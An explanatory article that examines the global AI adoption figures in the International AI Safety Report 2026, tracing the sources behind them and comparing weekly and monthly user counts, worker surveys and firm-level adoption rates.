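# Global AI adoption figures in the International AI Safety Report 2026

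## The report and what it says about AI use

The *International AI Safety Report* is a series of scientific reviews of what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they carry, and how developers and governments can manage those risks. The governments attending the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, mandated the series in November 2023. The first edition came out in January 2025. The second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before another summit in New Delhi. The second edition includes several claims about how many people use AI, how fast they adopted it, and how much use differs between countries.

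Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report series. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers of the second edition, heading a team of more than 30, and over 100 experts contributed in all. The British government commissioned the work, and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), as published on Bengio's website, describes an Expert Advisory Panel with one nominee each from 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The United States is not among the 29. The panel gave only technical feedback. The writers had full discretion over the content, and they make no policy recommendations.

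Reviewers from civil society and industry also commented on a draft. The industry list includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and also OpenAI and Microsoft, whose data lie behind two of the main adoption figures. (That is no sign of interference: the writers decided which comments to act on. But the two companies were on both sides of the process.)

The second edition covers less ground than the first. It focuses on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do, and drops earlier topics such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. The report mentions AI use mainly as background. Only section 2.3.1, on labour markets, discusses it at any length, in a few sentences and two charts. The report draws on evidence published before December 2025. A few references are later, including a set of OECD scenarios from 2026, but none of the main adoption sources is.

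### Terms

The report's glossary defines general-purpose AI as models or systems that can do a variety of tasks, as opposed to "narrow" AI built for one job, such as playing chess. A model is the trained program at the core, such as GPT-5, and a system is the product built around it, such as ChatGPT. People use systems, so those are what adoption figures count. Bengio and colleagues also classify image generators, and even programs that predict the structure of proteins, as general-purpose AI. Most adoption studies measure a slightly different category, generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code. ChatGPT belongs to both categories, and Bengio and colleagues switch between the two terms without comment.

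The glossary defines adoption as the point when people or organisations "start using a new technology", with no minimum amount of use. An adoption rate is then the share of a stated population that used AI in a stated period. A rate for adults under 65 will usually differ from a rate for everybody, and a rate for the past week will be lower than one for the past year. The report's figure of 700 million weekly users is a count rather than a rate, because it isn't given as a share of a population. Its figure of "over 50%" for some countries is a share of the population, but the report doesn't state the period.

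Bengio and colleagues write that 30% of American workers used general-purpose AI in December 2024, and that 46% did by the middle of 2025. This is an increase of 16 percentage points, or 53% relative to the starting share, so the same change can seem modest or enormous depending on which figure a writer gives.

Estimates of how many people use AI can come from surveys or telemetry. In a survey, researchers ask a sample of people whether they use AI and scale up the answers. Surveys can reach people whatever software they have, but the results depend on memory, on who agrees to answer, and on what each person takes "AI" to mean. Telemetry is usage data that software sends automatically to its maker. It doesn't depend on memory, but it covers only devices or accounts running the maker's own products, so analysts must still estimate how many people use those devices or accounts and how much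 everyone else uses AI.

### The wording, passage by passage

Bengio and colleagues describe the spread of AI in three main places: a page near the front headed "Key developments since the 2025 Report", the Introduction, and section 2.3.1. No two of these passages match. The official press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), contained a fourth version and came out the same day as the report. Journalists and analysts then wrote their own versions, including heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on a German technology news site.

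| Claim | Section 2.3.1 | Introduction | Key developments | Press release | heise online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | No total | "Almost a billion people" | "At least 700 million people", weekly | "At least 700 million people", weekly | "700 million people", weekly |
| Speed | Faster than "earlier technologies such as the internet", in the US | "Faster than many previous technologies in some places" | Faster than "previous technologies like the personal computer" | Same as Key developments | Faster than "earlier technologies like PCs" |
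| High end | "Over 50%" in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore | No figure | "Over 50% of the population" in some countries | "Over half of the population" in some countries | "Over 50 percent of the population" in some countries |
| Low end | "Under 10% in many lower-income economies" | No figure | "Likely" below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America | "Estimated" rates below 10% across the same regions | Below 10% in large parts of the same regions |

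The wording matters most in the second row. Section 2.3.1 makes the comparison only for the United States. Its chart plots the share of US adults aged 18 to 64 who reported using AI, the internet and the personal computer, at comparable points after each first reached the mass market. The Introduction, written for a more general reader, qualifies the claim only with "in some places". The Key developments page drops that qualifier, so the finding reads as if it applied worldwide. Everyone who worked from that page, including whoever wrote the press release, repeated the broader claim.

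The release keeps the smaller qualifications, "at least" and a version of "likely", although it shortens "highly uneven" to "uneven". The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report (2026) reissued the release under the same title two days later, and its note of the changes does not mention the adoption figures. The heise article and BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing from a British think tank, omit both "at least" and "likely", so they present a minimum as a total and an estimate as a measurement. Such omissions are common in news summaries, and neither is as misleading as leaving out "in the US".

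Both pieces also introduce a mistake by treating the user count as evidence of faster adoption. According to heise online, 700 million people use AI weekly and adoption was "thus" faster than for the PC. BISI describes the 700 million as "representing" faster adoption. The evidence for the speed claim is actually the US survey. The English heise text is a machine-assisted translation from German, which may partly explain the "thus". The original sentence makes this mistake easy because it joins the two claims with only the word "with".

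The summary is more cautious than the body on one point. The low-end figure is qualified with "likely" on the Key developments page but appears as plain fact in section 2.3.1.

The summary is less precise about who is counted and where adoption is low. The caption to the country chart specifies the working-age population, which in Microsoft's estimates means people aged 15 to 64, but the wording on the Key developments page is "the population". If children and pensioners use AI less than working-age people do, a country where just over half of working-age people use AI could be below half for the whole population. Section 2.3.1 groups the low-adoption countries by income, while the summary groups them by continent and includes "much of" Asia. That isn't wrong, exactly, but a reader of the summary would not guess that the only two countries section 2.3.1 names at the top, Singapore and the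 United Arab Emirates, are both in Asia.

The figures of "at least 700 million" weekly users and "almost a billion" users can both be true, because the first sets no upper limit. They are hard to compare, though, because the second has no time period. It counts people who use AI "in their daily lives for work and learning", but it can't mean that almost a billion people use AI every day if only 700 million use it every week, since every daily user is also a weekly user. It is probably a rougher estimate of the total, and the International AI Safety Report 2026 does not explain how it was reached.

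The report's other remarks on adoption are mostly narrower. Besides the rise among US workers, which comes from Hartley and colleagues (2025), section 2.3.1 gives usage by US sector, from 18% in the information industry to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. The sector figures come from Bonney and colleagues (2024), and the report's sentence does not mention that their survey covers firms rather than people. Elsewhere, the report says that coding assistants reached widespread use among software developers within one to four years of release, and that some "AI companion" apps (chatbots designed for emotional engagement) have tens of millions of users. It also says that many companies are struggling to adopt AI successfully. Under "Evidence gaps", section 2.3.1 includes a caution missing from the front of the report, that data on AI adoption and its links to employment are limited, with figures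 by occupation especially scarce outside the US.

### Where the figures come from

The Key developments page and the Introduction have no reference numbers, so readers have to look for the sources of their claims in later chapters. Two are easy to find. For the speed comparison, section 2.3.1 cites Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, which uses a US survey. For the country rates, the report cites Misra and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Diffusion*, a Microsoft paper that starts from data on Windows users and adjusts for computer ownership and mobile use.

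The report gives no citation for the 700 million figure anywhere it appears, but the number can be derived from section 2.3.2, on human autonomy. There, Bengio and colleagues report that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or approximately 490,000 people, show signs of acute mental health crises. Dividing 490,000 by 0.0007 gives exactly 700 million. The reference attached to the 490,000 is Chatterji and colleagues (2025), *How People Use ChatGPT*, a paper from OpenAI. The figure for "leading AI systems" is therefore very probably the weekly user count of ChatGPT alone, and "at least" would then account for users of all the other systems. The "almost a billion" figure can't be traced in this way.

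| Statement | Source | Kind of evidence | Asterisk in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 700 million weekly users | None cited; matches Chatterji and colleagues | OpenAI's usage records for ChatGPT | Yes |
| Almost a billion users | None cited | Not stated | None |
| Faster than the personal computer | Bick, Blandin and Deming | Survey of US adults aged 18 to 64 | No |
| Over 50% in some countries, under 10% in others | Misra and colleagues | Adjusted telemetry, largely from Windows | Yes |
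| US workers: from 30% to 46% | Hartley and colleagues | Survey of US workers | No |
| US sectors: 1.4% to 18% | Bonney and colleagues | Survey of US firms | No |

The asterisk in the last column is taken from the report, where it marks "industry-affiliated references". A note at the head of the reference list defines these as papers that a for-profit AI company published, or whose authors mostly work for one. The asterisk doesn't rate the quality of the evidence, and a company's own records may well be the best available count of its users. But the producer of a marked paper has an interest in the result, and outsiders may not be able to check the underlying data.

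Asterisks appear only next to reference numbers, so pages without reference numbers, such as the Key developments page, have none. Someone who reads only that page can't tell that the global user count and the country rates both trace back to AI companies, or that the one independent source of the three covers only the United States. The labelling can also be unclear in the body of the report. The caption to a chart of ChatGPT activities credits Chatterji and colleagues' paper to the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, while the reference list credits it to OpenAI, although the asterisk appears in both places. The sources are also not entirely separate, since the economist David Deming is an author of both the ChatGPT paper and the US survey.

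The series can be corrected between annual editions. In October 2025 the team began issuing shorter "Key Updates" because, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl argued in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, one report a year could not keep up with the field. Bengio described the first, in AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, as a bridge to the full report due in early 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Busch and colleagues, 2025), published a month later, covered technical safeguards and risk management. Both came out before the February 2026 edition, so neither could revise its adoption figures, and no later update appears to have done so. By December 2026 the evidence behind those figures is at least a year old, and the US survey data is about two years old.

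## Weekly users and the figure of 700 million

The weekly active users figure a company announces is the number of users or accounts that, according to its records, used the product at least once in a given week. The company decides what counts as "active" and what counts as one user.

On the first point, the notes to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* set a low bar: a user is active if they sent a message in the seven days before the start of the month. Somebody who opens the app, rereads an old conversation and leaves doesn't count. Somebody who types "thanks" does. (The charts in question also leave out under-18s, which OpenAI's headline totals may not.)

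The period over which users are counted matters at least as much. Suppose one person uses a chatbot every day, another only on Sundays, and a third only on the first of each month. On most Tuesdays the chatbot has one daily user. Its weekly count is two in most weeks and three in a week that includes the first. Its monthly count is three. So a product's monthly figure is at least as large as its weekly figure, which is at least as large as its daily figure.

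News reports often omit the period over which users are counted. When Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced its results in October 2026, Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reported that the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, had "reached 1 billion users". Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, gives the same figure as monthly users, which is a much weaker claim than a billion weekly users.

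Three other counts get mixed up with active users:

- Registered accounts include everyone who ever signed up, so they keep piling up after people lose interest. They also miss anyone who uses a service without logging in.
- Paying subscribers are a small minority. In December 2026 OpenAI put ChatGPT at more than 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom more than 100 million paid, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item relaying Bloomberg. That is about 8%.
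- People who have ever used a product include those who tried it once in 2023 and never went back. This total can't fall, except through deaths.

### The ChatGPT study

The report's 700 million very probably comes from OpenAI's paper *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which the National Bureau of Economic Research issued in September 2025. Aaron Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist, and most of the team also worked there. The paper covers use of ChatGPT's consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. According to its opening lines, as quoted by National Review, 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. That is about 2.6 billion a day, or 26 a week for the average user.

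That count, for one product, was about six months old when Bengio and colleagues published their report, and OpenAI had newer figures by then. 문 (2026), in *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, an article from the Korean site iNews24, lists 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and 900 million in February 2026, the month of the report's publication. The October figure falls inside the report's evidence window, so the writers could have used it. (The same list has ChatGPT passing 500 million in August 2025, which can't be squared with 700 million a month earlier. It is probably an older milestone with the wrong date.)

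Chatterji and colleagues put the share of the world's adults who had adopted ChatGPT at around 10%. *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?*, a podcast page from the Fuqua School of Business at Chatterji's university, gives "nearly 10%". These figures don't quite match 700 million users, which would be 12% of the world's roughly 5.8 billion adults, or 8.5% of all 8.2 billion people. The researchers may have allowed for people with more than one account, or rounded freely. Some of the 700 million may also be teenagers, who don't belong in a share of adults.

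The paper's other findings, on what people do with ChatGPT, come from a separate sample, so that sample's limits don't apply to the user count. An automated system sorted the sampled messages by topic so that nobody had to read them. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes the sample as 1.5 million conversations, while *What ChatGPT Users Want*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes it as 1.58 million messages sent between May 2024 and July 2025. One of the two probably uses the wrong word, since most conversations contain several messages. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, the sample excludes business and education accounts, users under 18, and anyone who wasn't logged in.

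That list describes the sample. The 700 million is a broader total, and one of its main weaknesses is that it includes people who weren't logged in.

### "At least", and what could make the number too high

"At least" is fair wording because the figure leaves out people who used only Gemini or Claude that week. It also leaves out people with work accounts because, as the Ars Technica article *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?* explains, it covers only ChatGPT's consumer plans (Free, Plus and Pro). Work accounts don't add much, since even in February 2026 OpenAI claimed only about 9 million paying business users, compared with 900 million weekly users, according to DoNews.

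The 700 million users are not quite 700 million people, although the discussion so far has assumed they are. According to a footnote in the ChatGPT paper, described in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, OpenAI counts logged-in users by their login details and everyone else by cookies, the small files that a website stores in a browser. Someone with two accounts can count twice, as can someone who uses ChatGPT without logging in on both a phone and a laptop, or who clears the browser's cookies between visits in the same week. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge in the footnote that their total can exceed the number of distinct people.

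Automated accounts would also inflate the total. A script that sends messages through an ordinary account counts as a user who "sent a message", unless OpenAI detects and removes it. Some errors lower the total, such as when a couple shares one login, but these are probably less common.

The report's figure of "at least 700 million people" is probably correct even if some of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users are duplicates or scripts, because it leaves out people who use only other leading systems. If one in ten of the 700 million were a duplicate or a script, 630 million people would remain, and the figure would still hold if 70 million others used only some other leading system that week. If the largest rival had 400 million weekly users, about 18% of them would have to be people who don't also use ChatGPT, which is a low threshold. If a quarter of the 700 million were duplicates, that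 share would rise to 44%. The true shares would be somewhat higher, since the rival's count would also include duplicates. Nobody has published the numbers needed to check this.

The footnote got little attention for a year. In December 2026, posts on social media cited it to challenge OpenAI's newer figure of 1.2 billion. Radar Digital adds that OpenAI has not made clear when it began to include logged-out visitors in its public totals, or whether the 2025 method still applies in full. OpenAI has an incentive to report a large number because it uses the 1.2 billion figure in its pitches to advertisers, although only people on the Free and Go plans see adverts. However, there is no proof that it inflated the count, and its own researchers disclosed the problem.

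### Adding up two services

Company figures can't simply be added together, because many people use more than one service. Take one service with 700 million weekly users and another with 400 million, and assume for the moment that each user is one person. The number of distinct people is

700 million + 400 million − the number who use both.

The overlap is subtracted because the sum double-counts everyone who uses both services. The total can range from 700 million, if all 400 million users of the smaller service also use the larger one, to 1.1 billion, if nobody uses both.

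| People who use both | Distinct people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 billion |
| 100 million | 1 billion |
| 150 million | 950 million |
| 250 million | 850 million |
| 400 million | 700 million |

The 400 million figure is invented, but it is plausible for mid-2025. Rijo's figures imply that the Gemini app had about 650 million monthly users in October 2025. *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that Gemini's monthly users grew by about 30% between August and November that year. Together, these figures suggest roughly 500 million monthly users in August, and the weekly figure would have been lower.

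In a poll of registered US voters, Epoch AI found that about 35% had used ChatGPT in the past week and 24% had used Gemini. The share who had used at least one could be anywhere from 35% to 59%, depending on how many had used both. If using one had no bearing on using the other, 35% of Gemini users would also have used ChatGPT. They would make up 8.4% of all the voters, so 50.6% would have used at least one. But people who use one chatbot are probably more likely than other people to use another, so the overlap should be larger and the total somewhat below 51%.

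The 35% overlap helps in assessing the report's unsourced figure of "almost a billion" users. In the invented example, it would mean that 140 million people use both services, leaving 960 million distinct people. This applies a US percentage to a worldwide sum, so it shows only that the number is possible. If ChatGPT's October 2025 figure of 800 million replaces the 700 million, a total of 950 million would require 250 million people to use both, or a little over 60% of the smaller service's users, which is also plausible. "Almost a billion" is therefore believable as a weekly count for late 2025, and more so as a monthly one. Unlike 700 million, it can't be treated as a minimum, because it depends on a guess about overlap.

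Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) says that "more than 1.2 billion people" have used AI tools in less than three years. This is higher than any total in the table but doesn't conflict with them, because it counts everyone who has ever used AI. Microsoft's announcement doesn't explain how it reached the figure. If the figure is about right and the 700 million are mostly distinct people, the number who used ChatGPT in a given week of July 2025 was a bit under 60% of the number who had ever tried any AI tool. The rest would be people who had stopped using AI, used it less than once a week, or regularly used a different tool.

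By coincidence, 1.2 billion is also the number of weekly ChatGPT users that OpenAI announced in September 2026. The two figures are a year apart and weekly use is a much stricter measure, but they look like the same statistic when quoted without their periods.

### User figures in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's count of weekly ChatGPT users was about 70% above the mid-2025 figure. According to 문, OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025, but growth slowed, partly because of competition from Google and Anthropic. ChatGPT took about four months to get from 800 to 900 million and another five to reach a billion. The headline of BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), from 31 July, omits the period over which users were counted, but 문 lists the billion with the earlier weekly figures.

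On 29 September, the Russian news agency Prime (ПРАЙМ) reported in *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026) that ChatGPT had reached 1.2 billion weekly users. It had added 200 million in 60 days, after taking most of a year to add the previous 200 million.

On 2 November Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, repeated the figure of 1.2 billion at an event in New York, as IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reported. DoNews' *ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿，搜索量达谷歌五分之一* adds that this was 200 million more than 60 days earlier, and describes growth of about 100 million every 30 days. That description exactly matches the 60 days from 31 July to 29 September, but it doesn't fit the November date. At the same pace, ChatGPT would have reached about 1.3 billion by the end of October and 1.4 billion by the end of November, yet in early December OpenAI was still saying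 "more than 1.2 billion". Most likely the comparison dates from September and people kept repeating it. Either growth has slowed since then, or OpenAI has a higher figure that it hasn't published, which would be unusual for the company.

The cause of the jump in August and September is unclear. It could be a real surge of new users or a change in whom OpenAI counts. In June 2026, TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* reported an estimate that provides a rough outside check on the size of OpenAI's totals. Sensor Tower, a market research firm, estimated that the ChatGPT app had a billion monthly users, when OpenAI's weekly total was between 900 million and a billion. The figures are similar, but they measure different things. A monthly count should be higher than a weekly one, but Sensor Tower's leaves out the many people who use ChatGPT only in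 a browser. The estimate also predates the jump, so it can't help explain it.

Google reports monthly users for its Gemini app, which had 950 million in July 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*, and passed a billion in October. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July that the app's daily users had tripled in a year, but didn't give the number. Monthly users had about doubled over roughly the same time, if the estimate of 500 million for August 2025 is right, so the choice between daily and monthly users affects the apparent growth as well as the size.

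| Product | Users | Period | Date of figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | More than 1.2 billion | Weekly | December 2026 | DoNews |
| Gemini app | 1 billion | Monthly | October 2026 | Rijo |
| AI Mode in Google Search | More than 1 billion | Monthly | July 2026 | Free Press Journal |

The table leaves out Meta AI and the Chinese assistants, so it isn't a ranking of the whole field. ChatGPT must have at least as many monthly users as weekly ones, so by the companies' own counts it has at least 200 million more monthly users than the Gemini app. The gap is probably wider, but calculating it would require ChatGPT's monthly figure.

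AI Mode, in the last row, is a feature of Google Search that answers questions like a chatbot. Google counts it separately from the Gemini app. Many people must use both, so adding the two together to get "two billion Gemini users" would count those people twice, as in the two-service example. The number of users also depends on what counts as using AI. A later study of ChatGPT conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), separates the deliberate use of a chatbot from AI that people run into elsewhere, such as the summaries now built into search engines and messaging apps. Someone who searches for a train time may not notice that AI wrote the paragraph they get. If such people count as users, the number of AI users approaches the number of people who use search engines, and the figure no longer measures how many people chose to use AI.

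This problem is worse for Meta AI than for the others. Meta has built the assistant into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, where billions of people already have accounts, so they can use it without installing an app or signing up. Comparisons such as The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compare Meta AI with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude. Readers need to know whether Meta's total counts only people who typed a question to the assistant or also those who tapped on it by accident while looking for a friend's name.

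Much AI use happens through other companies' software and isn't included in any user count. Rijo reported that requests from such software to Google's models had reached nearly 32 billion tokens (word fragments) a minute by October 2026, up 40% in three months. Some of these requests come from customer service chatbots and writing tools that people use, and some come from programs that run unattended.

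Chinese assistants such as ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek share few users with ChatGPT, because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China. Some people there reach it anyway, but OpenAI's total would still leave out nearly all users of the local assistants. This is close to the first row of the table in the two-service example, where nobody uses both.

With the late-2026 figures, the report's sentence would read "at least 1.2 billion people", about a fifth of the world's adults, with the same caveat about duplicates. An upper limit is much harder to set. ChatGPT and the Gemini app alone could have between 1.2 and 2.2 billion distinct weekly users, since Gemini can't have more weekly users than its one billion monthly users.

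## Occasional use, regular use and use by firms

A count of weekly users gives everyone in it the same weight, however much they use AI. One person might ask ChatGPT a single question a week, while a programmer might work with an AI coding assistant all day. A third person might never open a chatbot but read the AI-written summary that appears above their search results.

| | Sunday user | Programmer | Searcher |
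|---|---|---|---|
| Included in a company's weekly users | Yes | Yes | Depends on the company |
| Would say they use generative AI | Probably | Yes | Probably not |
| Uses AI every working day | No | Yes | Perhaps, without choosing to |
| Time with AI in a week | 5 minutes | 30 hours | Seconds |

If a programmer uses AI 360 times as much as someone who uses it only on Sundays, each still adds one to the total number of users. Such differences can also be missing from an average. The average ChatGPT user sent 26 messages a week in mid-2025, but the average would be the same if nine in ten users sent one message and the tenth sent 251.

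Surveys also have trouble counting people who see AI output only because Google added it to its search page. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, warn that their survey picks up only use that people are aware of, so they treat their figures as a lower bound. These searchers should be included in a count of the people AI output reaches, but probably not in a count of those who have taken up AI, since they didn't choose to use it.

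### Days, hours and time saved

The best measurements of how often people use AI cover workers in the United States. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports how often workers used generative AI in November 2025, based on the quarterly survey that Bick's team runs. About 41% said they used it for their job, 35% had used it at least once in the previous week, and only 12% had used it daily. Roughly three in ten users were therefore daily users. The proportion was almost the same a year earlier, because daily use and overall use both grew by a little under a third.

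Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found something similar with a different panel. About a third of the people who use AI at work do so every weekday, and the median user spends five hours a week on it. Gallup's estimate for mid-2025, which Allen also cites, was lower, at 8% of all workers using AI daily. (None of these shares can turn ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users into a number of daily users, because those 700 million are not a sample of American workers.)

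The latest figures on hours, in the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, come from the Bick team's survey and run to the second quarter of 2026. By then 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for work in the past week, and workers as a whole spent 6.3% of their hours with its help. Dividing one by the other gives the share of their own hours that users spent with AI:

6.3% ÷ 39.2% = 16.1%

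That is about six and a half hours of a 40-hour week, assuming AI users work the same hours as everyone else. The calculation for late 2024 gives nearly the same result.

| | Late 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used AI for work in the past week | 26.3% | 39.2% |
| Share of all work hours with AI assistance | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Implied share of users' own hours | 15.6% | 16.1% |

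The first column combines Allen's figures for November 2024 with the FRED Blog's starting figure for hours. That figure should date from the same month, since the survey has no earlier comparable data on hours. If so, nearly all of the growth in hours came from more people using AI rather than from each person using it for longer. Bick and colleagues also find that average weekly hours among people who use AI at work have been flat, with a mild rise for use outside work. The FRED Blog, however, concludes that existing users are "leaning on it more heavily".

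The average time users spend on AI can stay flat even when individual users are spending more. Bick and colleagues find that experienced users apply AI to more of their tasks than newcomers do. If newcomers also spend less time using it, a steady supply of them would hold the average down.

Time saved is harder to measure than use. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, tracks the hours that workers say AI saved them as a share of all hours worked, including those of people who don't use AI. The share was 1.6% in the first quarter of 2025, dipped slightly that summer, and has been about 2.2% since the start of 2026. For people who used AI in a given week, that works out to 5.6% of their hours, or two and a quarter hours in a 40-hour week. Users report saving about one hour for every three they spend using AI. The saving per user has changed little.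 In February 2025, *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) put it at 5.4%, and inferred a 1.1% rise in productivity across the workforce.

These time savings are based on users' guesses about how long a job would have taken without AI. Danish data give some reason for caution. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of chatbot use to official employment records. Workers reported productivity benefits, and most employers in the occupations most exposed to AI had chatbot initiatives, but the study found no effect on earnings or recorded hours. The savings may still be real, because someone who finishes a report early may just start the next one or take a break.

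Use of AI also varies between jobs. Bick and colleagues showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did, and which they did with AI. Among computer programmers, 81% used generative AI for work, compared with under 8% of receptionists. The researchers call adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 80% of occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but only about 15% had rates above 70%. The task with the highest rate was reading documents to gather technical information, at 61%.

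"Shallow" here refers to how many people in the same line of work use AI, not to how long each of them spends on it. An occupation in which a third of workers use AI all day would still count as shallow. Records of chatbot conversations can't show this because they contain nothing about people who don't use chatbots. They can also mislead about what the users are doing. Bick and colleagues note that more than 15% of classified ChatGPT conversations fell under editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations whose official task list includes it. Without information about users' jobs, the classification software can't distinguish a lawyer tidying up a contract from an editor.

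### The report's figures for US workers and sectors

The International AI Safety Report 2026 says that the share of US workers using AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025, citing a 2025 version of a paper by Hartley and colleagues. The paper's July 2026 version no longer supports the 46% figure. Hartley and colleagues now say that adoption at work rose sharply in early 2025 and then settled in the mid-to-high 30s for the rest of the year. If the 30% starting point still holds, the rise was less than 10 percentage points instead of 16.

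The revised figures are closer to those of Bick's team, who ask the same question, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" In their survey, the share was about 41% in November 2025 and reached 45% only in May 2026, so the report's 46% was roughly a year early. The question sets no time period or minimum amount of use, so a worker who asks AI one question a fortnight can truthfully say yes.

The two surveys still differ on the end of 2025. Hartley and colleagues measured a decline and linked it to falling Google searches for "ChatGPT" and "Gemini". Allen reports that the Bick team's data for the quarter to November showed the fastest growth in work use since the series began. Both teams recruit from commercial survey panels and weight the answers to match the workforce, so it isn't obvious which to believe. But the later rise to 45% in the Bick survey makes a lasting decline look unlikely.

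The report's sector figures, which range from 18% in information to 1.4% in construction and agriculture, are shares of firms. They come from *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024), which used a US Census Bureau survey that ran from September 2023 to February 2024, two years before the report came out. The Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. A building firm whose office manager drafted emails with ChatGPT could reasonably answer no. At the end of the survey period, 5.4% of all firms answered yes. Bonney and colleagues note that some firms also use AI embedded in other companies' software without knowing it.

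In November 2025 the Bureau changed the question to cover AI "in any of its business functions". Allen's figures imply that about 9.6% of firms were using AI in September under the old wording, and he puts the share at about 18% by the end of the year under the new one. In manufacturing the share went from roughly 5% to 12%. Very little of this increase can be real growth, since only a few months separate the two readings. Most of it comes from the change of wording, so joining the old and new series would overstate growth.

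The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put AI use in the information sector, which includes publishing, software and telecoms, at 39.7% by May 2026. The share depends heavily on what is counted.

| What the figure counts in the US information sector | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | September 2023 to February 2024 | 18% | Bonney and colleagues |
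| Workers employed by those firms | September 2023 to February 2024 | 22% | Bonney and colleagues |
| Firms using AI in any business function | May 2026 | 40% | U.S. Census Bureau |
| Workers using generative AI for their job | November 2025 | 70% | Allen |

At the low end of the range, the Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* still reports that under 10% of firms in agriculture and construction use AI. Yet Hartley and colleagues list construction among the industries where workers are most likely to use it. Both could be true if the construction workers who answer online surveys mostly have office jobs, such as estimator or project manager. The sample of construction workers may also be too small to trust. The safety report does not mention that its 1.4% and 46% figures come from two surveys that rank construction at opposite ends.

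### Firms and the 88% figure

Stanford University's *AI Index 2026*, a yearly collection of AI statistics, reports that 88% of organisations use AI. Official surveys found rates less than a quarter as high. The U.S. Census Bureau found that 19.8% of American businesses were using AI in the period ending 3 May 2026. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 19.95% of EU enterprises used it in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

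The 88% comes from an annual survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, in which individuals answer for their organisations. An organisation counts as an adopter if it regularly uses AI in at least one business function, so a company of 50,000 people qualifies even if only one marketing team regularly uses it. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* gives McKinsey's 2024 result for generative AI alone, by the same measure, as 71%. Bonney and colleagues' 2024 paper classes an earlier McKinsey survey among "unrepresentative samples", meaning that the respondents don't represent businesses in general.

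| Survey | Who answers | What counts as a yes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, in the AI Index 2026 | People at organisations worldwide, not a representative sample | Regular use in at least one business function | 88% of organisations |
| Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, November 2025 | 1,032 responses from senior leaders of US firms | Use of any of seven kinds of AI | 69% of firms in the sample |
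| U.S. Census Bureau, May 2026 | Representative sample of US businesses with employees | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 19.8% of firms |
| Eurostat, 2025 | EU enterprises with at least 10 employees | Use of AI technologies | 20% of firms |

The Atlanta survey, which Allen describes, helps explain how a figure like 88% can arise. More than a quarter of its responses came from firms with at least 250 employees, although such firms make up under 1% of US firms. Its list of AI technologies included robotics and machine learning as well as text generation. A sample that overrepresented large firms and a broad definition of AI were enough to produce a figure of 69% in the same month that the Census Bureau began finding that fewer than one in five US firms used AI.

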